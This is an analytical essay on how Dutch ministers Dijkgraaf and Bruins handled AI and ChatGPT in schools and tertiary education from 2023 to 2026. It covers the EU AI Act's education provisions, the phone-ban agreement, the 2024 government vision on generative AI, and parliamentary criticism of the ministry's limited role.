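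Certain uses in education counted as high-risk, depending on the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's proposal included software for deciding on admission or assessing students, where a mistake can affect the course of someone's education. A program that a school buys to mark essays would therefore be high-risk, but a pupil's use of ChatGPT to write one would not. Dijkgraaf wrote on 6 July that the ministry had supported this approach and broadened its scope. The day before, he had told the House that two committees of the European Parliament also wanted generative AI to comply with EU law and fundamental rights from the development stage.

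The EU adopted the Act in 2024. Its high-risk list for education now includes systems that evaluate learning outcomes, including those that use the results to steer a pupil's learning, and systems that monitor tests for cheating. Adaptive software and the exam-monitoring software that worried D66 can both count as high-risk. Since February 2025 the Act has also banned AI that infers emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The high-risk requirements were to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest. For at least three years after Dijkgraaf's letters, schools had to rely on older rules, such as privacy law, which protects pupils' data but sets no quality standard for marking software.

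### The letter of 6 July on schools

Dijkgraaf alone signed the vision for schools that Wiersma had promised, the Ministerie van OCW's *Aandachtig digitaliseren in het funderend onderwijs* (2023). Its central idea is that AI differs from earlier digital tools. Dijkgraaf wrote that until a few years earlier digitalisation had affected only the teacher's toolbox, but that with AI "an actor joins the classroom" (translated). The Education Council similarly held that intelligent technology shifts the division of roles.

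He concluded from this that teachers should be "at the wheel" (translated) in developing AI. He predicted that technology would never be able to replace them, and supported this with the council's statement that only a teacher has broad attentiveness and pedagogical sensitivity. He also would not want technology to replace teachers even if it could. This value judgement does not depend on what AI can do, which makes it a safer basis for policy than the prediction.

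The letter then sets out four aims for teachers. They should have room to innovate and to set limits, confidence in their own digital skills, good and affordable materials, and safe infrastructure. For ChatGPT in particular, the letter offers schools articles and guidance from Kennisnet, European ethical guidelines and an online course. Dijkgraaf asked each school to develop its own vision of digitalisation, based on its view of good education, but he gave no date for this and did not tell schools what to allow.

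### How much a minister can require

In March Dijkgraaf and Wiersma "embraced" the call for a more active government. Eight days later they described the ministry as mainly a "connector and facilitator" (translated). On 5 July Dijkgraaf wrote that he could not oblige schools and publishers to do anything.

Context explains part of the contradiction. The description of 28 March was a reply to a question about tertiary education, where the ministers thought institutions were large enough to do much themselves. They had promised more involvement mainly for schools. In July, Dijkgraaf was responding to a question about forcing suppliers to base their teaching materials on evidence, not talking about AI in general. He cited the constitutional freedom of schools and publishers' freedom to decide what they sell.

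The remark was too sweeping even about teaching materials. In the letter he signed a day later, he called the existing voluntary agreements between schools and suppliers insufficient and too noncommittal, and said the ministry was examining whether it could make such agreements compulsory. He also wrote that all schools would have to meet digital security standards by 2027, with supervision and enforcement. A minister who lacks a power can ask parliament for it, as long as the law respects the freedom of education.

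The ministry had good reasons for restraint in 2023. ChatGPT was a few months old, and the ministers admitted that on some points they knew too little to make good policy. A detailed national rule might soon have been out of date. Teachers of Dutch and teachers of programming also need different rules, and they are better placed than officials in The Hague to judge what their pupils have to master unaided. State Secretary Tielen took the same position in June 2026, when she reminded the House that it does not prescribe the methods teachers use in class (Tweede Kamer, *Digitalisering, leermiddelen en ondersteuningsstructuur in het funderend onderwijs*).

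One argument against restraint is that if institutions could not answer the ministers' four questions alone, it did not help much to say that they should act first. A school can decide when pupils may use a chatbot, but it cannot build one that protects their data or negotiate with OpenAI on equal terms. In the same June debate, Rooderkerk and Moorman asked for a safe public AI service for schools, and Tielen said that Kennisnet was already exploring the idea. *Publieke AI-voorziening funderend onderwijs*, a government letter of October 2026 on the parliamentary monitoring site 1848.nl, mentions calls from the education sector for more public control over AI.

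This argument is persuasive for shared services and dealings with suppliers, but much less so for lessons. The ministry could have started on such a service sooner without telling teachers how to teach. It had some reason to be cautious, because Dijkgraaf's predecessor had asked the European Commission to support public alternatives to the big platforms, and by March 2023 this had produced no concrete result for education. In July Dijkgraaf promised to explore open-source options further, preferably with other European countries, and warned that this would take patience.

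### Phones and ChatGPT

The ministry could also act without a law, as it did on mobile phones. In November 2022 Peters and Beertema (2022) asked for a law banning phones from classrooms. In a later motion, the same members asked Wiersma to discuss with parents, schools and researchers how best to keep phones out, and whether a national ban would help. The ministry then reached an agreement with organisations of schools, teachers, parents and pupils, which Dijkgraaf presented to the House in a letter on 4 July 2023 (Ministerie van OCW, 2023). Phones and other devices would stay out of class in secondary schools unless pupils were using them for learning.

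Every secondary school was meant to have a policy on this basis by 1 January 2024. Researchers would take measurements in October 2023 and June 2024, after which the ministry would consider whether a law was necessary. In the agreement, the Ministerie van OCW (2023) and the other parties urged schools to work out clear rules with teachers, parents and pupils, and allowed exceptions for individual pupils who need a phone for their health or safety. Officials preferred the agreement to a statutory ban because they expected it to work faster and give schools a greater sense of ownership.

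Dijkgraaf did not legally ban phones or ChatGPT, but phones got a national norm, a target date, two measurements and the possibility of a law, and ChatGPT got none of these. Some of the difference is easy to justify, because Dijkgraaf could cite research showing that non-educational phone use distracts pupils, and a teacher can see a phone on a desk. ChatGPT was new, could be useful in a lesson, and caused most of its problems at home. The phone agreement also covers part of what Ephraim wanted, since a pupil who secretly consults a chatbot on a phone or laptop in class is breaking it.

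The lack of an agreement on AI like the one on phones is harder to justify. The ministry could have asked every school to adopt an AI policy by a certain date and left the content to the school. Rooderkerk and Moorman stated in June 2026 that only 5% of primary and secondary schools had one. They did not give a source for the figure, and a school without a written policy may still handle AI sensibly. For phones, the Ministerie van OCW's *Nulmeting mobiele telefoons funderend onderwijs* (2024) summarises a survey of almost 600 secondary school leaders. In it, 80% said their schools had taken measures before the agreement took effect, and the rest said they had made a policy since. Schools also reported that pupils had become more sociable and concentrated better (Ministerie van OCW, 2024). These are the schools' own impressions, and because most schools had already acted, only part of the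 change can be credited to the agreement. An agreement on AI would have had to achieve more, because schools had done much less beforehand.

By 2026 members of parliament were treating phones and AI as one subject. In the June debate, Boomsma, of the conservative party JA21, argued that it is extremely difficult to keep AI out of homework and school assignments. He therefore asked for a strict guideline that phones stay at home or in a locker for the whole school day, and Tielen adopted his motion. Boomsma also wanted advice on teaching and testing writing without AI. Ephraim had raised a similar worry about writing three years earlier. Tielen thought collecting examples was a good idea, and said pupils' writing was getting worse partly because of digitalisation and AI, and partly because they practised too little.

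## September 2023 to 2025: the caretaker minister, the national vision and the successor's letter

The cabinet fell on 7 July 2023, the day after Dijkgraaf signed the letter on schools. He stayed on as caretaker minister for almost a year. In an interview with HOP, he called the fall "a defeat". An outgoing minister can no longer work on new policies, according to Erasmus Magazine's report on the interview, *Dijkgraaf ponders next ‘chapter’*.

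In practice he had more room than that. That September, Cursor's *Dijkgraaf praises internationalisation and his own continuum* explained that the House decides which plans are "controversial" and must wait until after the elections, and Dijkgraaf was still preparing a bill on international students. In Erasmus Magazine's *A day with Robbert Dijkgraaf*, a profile from the spring of 2024, he said he had never quite felt like a caretaker minister and had even found it "a bit liberating". His caretaker status alone therefore does not explain why he kept some of the government's promises on AI in these months and not others.

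### The speech in Enschede

On 4 September 2023 Dijkgraaf spoke at the opening of the University of Twente's academic year, in a theatre in Enschede. "Everything, and I truly mean everything, will change," he began, naming the climate crisis, the energy transition and new technologies such as AI. He was confident that society could cope, pointing to Enschede's shift from textiles to high technology and to the students he had met that day, who embraced the promise of new technology. He called for closer cooperation between the types of tertiary education, more respect for vocational education, and more attention to people's ability to push their own boundaries.

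Dijkgraaf mentioned chatbots under the last of these. According to *Dijkgraaf*, Waning's report for the university's news site, he said that the human mind has a unique gift for inventing something that wasn't there before, and that "only creativity can make something out of nothing". He therefore wanted education to do much more to encourage creativity, resilience, adaptability, the ability to deal with uncertainty and stress, and cooperation with everyone, whatever the differences. "No chatbot can compete with that," he concluded.

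The news agency ANP reported the remark differently. *Dutch politicians warn about AI's threat in academic year opening speeches*, the NL Times version of the agency's story, quotes it as "No chatbot can match creativity, resilience, and robustness". Dijkgraaf apparently spoke Dutch except for a few words to international students, so both versions are translations. The agency left out cooperation, added that these skills might be included in citizenship courses, and presented the remark as a warning about the dangers of AI. In Waning's account, Dijkgraaf hardly warns of anything and sounds cheerful about technology. Cursor's report of the same speech is mostly about international students and does not mention chatbots.

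Other cabinet members said more about AI that day. In Tilburg, Van Huffelen called generative AI an "infinitely larger" challenge than ordinary AI and proposed an international centre in the Netherlands to research, test and regulate it. Karien van Gennip, the minister of social affairs, told students in Delft that only a strong government could secure the opportunities of AI without losing sight of people and ethics. At the opening of the 2026 academic year, State Secretary Aerdts addressed Leiden University in a speech titled *Keuzes in de AI-revolutie* ("Choices in the AI revolution").

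Neither account of the Enschede speech includes any evidence for the claim about chatbots. The claim follows only if people alone can invent things. This was the third time in 2023 that Dijkgraaf had based a view of education on something AI supposedly could not do. In March he and Wiersma had written that ChatGPT could not derive meaning from a text, and in July he had predicted that technology would never replace teachers.

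The part about creativity was doubtful at the time and is wrong now, because invention is no longer unique to humans. According to the vision that Dijkgraaf helped present four months later, generative AI produces new molecules and materials much faster than people can, and composes melodies that may inspire musicians. By late 2026, AI systems have also produced original mathematics.

Students will need resilience however good chatbots become, because a chatbot that can write their essays still can't be resilient for them. They will also need to get on with people they disagree with, for the same reason. Dijkgraaf could have defended creativity in this way too, as worth having for its own sake or as necessary for making good use of a machine's ideas. That argument would have been stronger, because a school that teaches whatever machines can't yet do has to change its curriculum every time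 they improve.

Four days after the speech, Dijkgraaf sent the House a foresight study on tertiary education and science in 2040. In his covering letter (Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science, 2023), he gave a better reason for teaching such skills. He cited labour-market researchers who expected all kinds of work to require broad skills, both analytical and interpersonal. However, their report dates from 2021, and chatbots have since become good at analytical work.

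The letter is also more cautious than the speech. In Enschede, Dijkgraaf had said education should do much more to develop resilience, but in the letter he left open how far tertiary education is responsible for resilience at all. He explained that, as a member of a caretaker cabinet, he would give only urgent themes and choices for others to make, instead of the vision of the future he had planned. According to Erasmus Magazine, he told HOP it was unfortunate that he could no longer influence what happened with the study.

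### The government-wide vision of January 2024

In April 2023 the House adopted, by a large majority, a motion by Dekker-Abdulaziz and Rajkowski asking the cabinet for a vision on generative AI. Officials held sessions with experts, companies and citizens from June to November, including a meeting about ethical dilemmas in higher education, and the government asked the Rathenau Instituut for a study. Van Huffelen, Adriaansens and Dijkgraaf sent the vision to the House on 18 January 2024. All three signed the covering letter (Dutch government, 2024), also on behalf of the ministers of the interior and social affairs, so neither the letter nor the vision is Dijkgraaf's own text.

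The vision rests on four principles. Developers and users of generative AI in the Netherlands must work safely and fairly, and the technology must serve human wellbeing and autonomy and contribute to sustainability and prosperity. Hardly anyone would object to these, so the six lines of action matter more:

- cooperation within the Netherlands and internationally;
- close monitoring of developments;
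- legislation, above all the European AI Act;
- more knowledge and skills;
- experiments with generative AI, including inside government;
- strict supervision and enforcement.

The full text of the Dutch government's *Overheidsbrede visie Generatieve AI* has a separate passage on learning. Following the Rathenau Instituut, the cabinet distinguished between generative AI as a production tool, a learning tool and a problem solver. As a learning tool, it can summarise and explain material, write practice questions, translate texts, and adapt its feedback to a pupil's learning patterns. Users can also ask it to explain an idea again in another way or in more detail. Teachers can use it to design lessons and improve their materials. The cabinet added that generative AI could predict from past data which students may need extra support.

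The passage describes what the technology can do but gives no results showing that pupils learn more with it. The last example, predicting which students will struggle, fits badly with the others because it is a job for older kinds of AI. A system trained on past students can also repeat past inequalities. The cabinet warned about that kind of bias a few pages later but did not apply the warning to this case.

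The cabinet mentioned the risk that people may lose knowledge and skills, particularly creativity, critical reflection and comprehension, if generative AI takes over more of their thinking. It also feared that their social development could suffer if AI replaces more human contact. The concern about skills is close to Ephraim's worry a year earlier about lost writing practice. It is also a better reason to teach creativity than the one Dijkgraaf had given in Enschede, because people can lose a skill they don't use, whether or not a machine has it too.

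The thirteen-page covering letter that the ministers signed says generative AI can help pupils learn by explaining difficult concepts and producing practice material, but it omits the risk that pupils might lose skills.

The cabinet expected critical and structured thinking to become more important at every level of education, because people have to judge a growing quantity of generated text, images and code. The ministers had reached the same conclusion in March 2023, but with a mistaken argument that the vision does not repeat. The vision lists four actions on skills. Three were already under way: NOLAI's research into the consequences of generative AI, a project on responsible AI at universities of applied sciences, and a fixed place for digital literacy in the school curriculum. The fourth, strengthening the digital skills and awareness of people in the Netherlands, was new and had no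 end date.

None of the four concerned grading or fraud, and the covering letter mentions neither. A government-wide document has to cover a lot, and the ministers may have thought that exams belonged in the separate vision for tertiary education, which did not exist yet.

### Dijkgraaf's statement on talent and computing power

The Dutch government also issued an English press release with a statement from each of the three. Van Huffelen did not want to leave people's economic security to big technology companies, and Adriaansens wanted Europe to catch up with Asia and the United States. Dijkgraaf called for "greater knowledge and more skills". He said the key was to develop and keep AI talent, so that Europe could have generative AI that met its own standards and values. The government was also considering investments in supercomputers and computing power, at home and with the EU.

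Most of this statement appears almost word for word in the covering letter, under the fourth line of action. It is therefore weak evidence of what Dijkgraaf personally thought, though he agreed to put his name to it.

In March 2023 Dijkgraaf and Wiersma had asked about teachers, pupils and schools. By January 2024 the emphasis had moved far from the classroom, and "skills" meant mainly those needed to build language models. This was a natural concern for a minister who was also responsible for science, and universities do teach those skills. But training AI researchers does not by itself help a history lecturer tell whether a thesis is the student's own work.

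The ambition was also large for the money available. The cabinet wrote that the computing power used to train generative models was quadrupling every year, and that the cost made it virtually impossible for Dutch organisations to join the leading developers. It therefore considered European cooperation necessary. GPT-NL, the open Dutch language model that SURF and two other non-profit organisations planned to build, received €13.5 million. In the English press release, Dijkgraaf wants the Netherlands to "remain competitive" in language models. The Dutch letter has only "be competitive" (translated), which fits the cabinet's analysis better, since the cabinet described even the few European developers as behind their American and Chinese rivals.

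Although it was a caretaker, the cabinet published a full vision with dozens of actions. Its main concession to that status was to leave decisions on some possible new measures, and the money for them, to its successor.

### Last remarks in office

The spring 2024 profile in Erasmus Magazine contains no remark on AI, though Dijkgraaf did talk about innovation in education. At an award ceremony for lecturers, he said that education "is not the most innovative branch of society" and that a visitor from the Middle Ages would still recognise the structure of a lecture room. Earlier that day, he had received a report on the humanities. He said that although a minister sits at the top of the hierarchy, the universities, the research council and others have to carry out such a report's recommendations, and his role is to encourage them. He had taken much the same approach in his policy on ChatGPT.

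Dijkgraaf returned to AI in a written exchange with the Senate in June 2024, less than three weeks before he left office. Senators of the SGP, an orthodox Protestant party, had asked whether digital literacy should include critical reflection on what technology can and cannot do, as well as skill in using it. They had noticed that a recent paper on citizenship teaching in vocational schools mentioned digitalisation three times but never mentioned AI. According to the news agency, Dijkgraaf had wanted to make room for creativity and resilience in citizenship teaching.

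Van Huffelen, Dijkgraaf and Mariëlle Paul, the minister for schools, replied that they agreed. They wrote that the new citizenship requirements for vocational schools left room for digital literacy, that teachers would get a guide, and that students should learn to reflect critically on innovations at work and in society. The requirements did not make digital literacy mandatory, so how much students heard about AI would still depend on the school.

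The senators also asked what more the government would do for students whose future jobs AI would change. The ministers' main example was a project that had brought more than 160 people from technology companies into schools around Eindhoven as part-time teachers. It had started in 2020 and was not specifically about AI. The ministers were also considering whether a travelling AI exhibition that had visited 18 libraries could be adapted for schools. This was a meagre answer, more than a year and a half after ChatGPT's release, to a question about the sector Dijkgraaf had said he most wanted people to value.

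### The vision for tertiary education

Dijkgraaf and Wiersma had promised to send the House a vision on digitalisation in tertiary education, with attention to ChatGPT, before the summer of 2023. Dijkgraaf left in July 2024 without having delivered it. His successor, Eppo Bruins, wrote in a letter of 4 March 2025 that he was now carrying out the promise (Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science, 2025), some twenty months after Dijkgraaf's deadline. Bruins dated the original commitment to 2021, before Dijkgraaf took office, so Dijkgraaf had inherited the commitment and then set the deadline.

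Bruins did not explain the delay. The fall of the cabinet probably contributed, as it had with the foresight study. But the deadline had already passed when the cabinet fell, and the caretaker cabinet still published its vision on generative AI. The ministry may also have felt less need to write one itself, because by January 2024 Npuls was working on an AI vision for the whole of tertiary education.

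The House received a report by the research firm Dialogic, *Zicht op digitalisering in het mbo, hbo en wo* ("A view of digitalisation in tertiary education"), with Bruins's reaction. The report combined existing visions and reports, including those of the Rathenau Instituut and the Education Council. Dialogic found that technologies such as AI could improve teaching and adapt it better to individual students, could help or harm students' wellbeing, and brought risks such as disinformation and information overload.

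Bruins responded that institutions are responsible for the content and form of their teaching, and that their staff should weigh whether and how to use new technology. He asked them to start from the Rathenau Instituut's three values of justice, humanity and autonomy. For AI he referred mainly to Npuls and the European AI Act. Npuls had published a first partial vision, on AI and equal opportunities, in November 2024. Institutions were setting up the first fourteen of the programme's centres for lecturers.

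His letter deals with online exams and the software that monitors them, which had been controversial during the pandemic. It doesn't mention ChatGPT or generative AI, and it gives no advice on essays or theses. The letter is an adequate answer to the promise of 2021, but it leaves out the main point of the promise of March 2023, which Dijkgraaf had made because students were already using ChatGPT.

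### Was the minister's role too limited?

When Dijkgraaf left, Erasmus Magazine predicted in *On outgoing minister Dijkgraaf* that most of his policies would "disappear into the shredder". His approach to AI survived, and members of parliament criticised his successor, Bruins, for it. In April 2025 the left-wing group GroenLinks-PvdA asked Bruins whether he was taking too limited a role. Its members objected that policy on digital education consisted almost entirely of temporary subsidy programmes, and found his involvement lacking, particularly on AI. They also asked whether he had any say if the institutions' vision of AI did not match his policy. BBB, a farmers' party, asked for more central direction because tertiary institutions did not know how they could use AI in assessment.

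Bruins replied on 4 July, in the exchange published by the Tweede Kamer. He denied that he was standing aside. He said that education laws let him act on quality, that privacy law and the AI Act applied to institutions, and that all publicly funded institutions had committed to public values in an agreement under Npuls, which he would monitor. The programme would run until 2031. It had been awarded €140 million and was applying for a further €420 million that the government had reserved for it.

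Institutions were free to decide how to use language models and which rules to set, and Bruins thought that the sector "emphatically" had to work out any common framework itself (translated). He would steer and support "where necessary" (translated), but he did not say when that would be or what he would do if he disagreed with the institutions. This left the most pointed of GroenLinks-PvdA's questions unanswered. He gave BBB nearly the same paragraph, although it had asked for something different.

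He could point to some progress. Npuls had by then published a second partial vision, on AI in tests and exams, which came closer to what lecturers had needed in 2023 than anything Dijkgraaf had signed. Two more were still to come, one on the labour market and curriculum and one on sustainability. Tertiary institutions were also developing EduGenAI, a platform meant to let them use generative AI from several suppliers on their own terms. It partly addresses what Dijkgraaf and Wiersma had asked in March 2023 about protecting public values.

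A joint vision doesn't oblige any university to tell its students clearly what counts as fraud, though. Bruins was willing to impose duties on cybersecurity, and confirmed in the same reply that he was bringing publicly funded universities and universities of applied sciences under a new law with a duty of care and a supervisor. Compulsion is easier to defend for security than for exam rules, because security is further removed from the content of teaching. Still, Bruins did not propose even a duty to publish clear rules on AI.
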